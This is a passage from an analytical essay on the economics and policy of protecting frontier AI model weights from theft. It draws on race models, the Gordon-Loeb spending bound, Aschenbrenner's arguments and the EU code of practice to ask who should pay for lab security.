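With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. The model doesn't include theft, but if theft halved the lead to 0.2, that safety level would fall to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. These figures apply only within the model, but the direction of the change supports the case for security. The paper also found that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's abilities, which is an argument for hiding progress as well as weights.

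Economists who study leakage have found an opposing effect. In a 1988 model by Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, two companies do research to cut their costs, and a fixed share of each one's results leaks to the other. The more that leaks, the less each company spends on research, because part of the benefit goes to its competitor. Better security therefore makes research more profitable and encourages labs to do more of it, so a lab whose weights are safe has more time for caution but also more reason to hurry towards the next model.

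The outcome depends on what a leader does with its lead. In the 2016 model, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows, because it fears disaster and has no investors or quarterly sales to worry about. Real labs have investors and sales to consider, and critics inside OpenAI complained that competition left little time for precautions. The outcome also depends on how rivals react. A rival that can't steal the leader's model may give up, but it may also build more data centres or try sabotage. A leader seems to need security in order to be cautious, but security seems less likely to make it cautious.

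### Who should pay?

A lab pays the whole cost of its security but bears only part of the loss if that security fails. Thiergart considers the lost property much less damaging than the removal of the model's safeguards, and the victims of an attack with a stolen model may not be the lab's customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) includes discussions in which experts likewise treated weight theft as a geopolitical risk and thought many labs' security was still closer to that of a university or a start-up.

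Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly general assumptions, a company that considers only its own losses should spend no more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on security. Suppose a lab faces a 30 per cent chance of a theft that would cost it $2 billion. Its expected loss is $600 million, so it should spend at most about $220 million. If the theft would also cost other people $8 billion, the total expected loss is $3 billion, and the ceiling rises to about $1.1 billion. Managers who count only the lab's own losses could therefore act sensibly and still spend a fifth of what might be justified.

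Open models also reduce the incentive to protect weights. Dean expected American companies to make security a low priority in 2025, partly because DeepSeek had brought open models closer to the best closed ones, which would make a stolen model worth less. He thought Chinese companies would see even less point in secrecy, because a company that is behind gains more from sharing with its neighbours than it loses to the leader.

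In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes lab security as a tragedy of the commons. A lab that slows its research by 10 per cent for security falls behind its American competitors, but if all of them did so, none would lose ground to the others. He says the country would be better off if its labs worked at 90 per cent speed and kept their edge than if they worked at full speed and spies stole it.

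That comparison assumes that everything leaks without the measures and nothing leaks with them. At 90 per cent speed, American labs would lose 1.2 months of lead a year to a rival that kept its old pace, so a seven-month lead would last almost six years. If theft would otherwise erase the lead at once, the measures are clearly worth the slower pace. If theft would shorten the lead by only a month each year, the measures would shorten it slightly more than theft would, though this calculation leaves out terrorists and other thieves.

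A common standard would deal with the competitive problem, because no lab would lose customers to a less careful one. The European Union has the beginnings of one in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Signatories must say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The duty to guard a model may therefore last only as long as its lead over downloadable ones, which makes sense if the purpose is to prevent misuse.

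A security standard doesn't give labs the means to stop a foreign intelligence service. The post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that reaching the highest security level could take five years of research and development, and proposes a partnership between companies and the government. Dean's polls also found broad agreement that companies would need state help. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security specialist who thought that even a crash programme by a private company would probably fail to keep the most valuable weights from China, and that only something like a government project could cut the risk below 10 per cent.

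Governments could vet staff, share warnings, have their own hackers test a lab's defences, and pay for equipment that protects the public more than the lab. But officials who pay for security may expect a say in what the lab builds and who works there, and a large company can absorb strict rules more easily than a new one. Vetting would also require a lab to hand its staff's records to a government, which could lose them. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the United States government.
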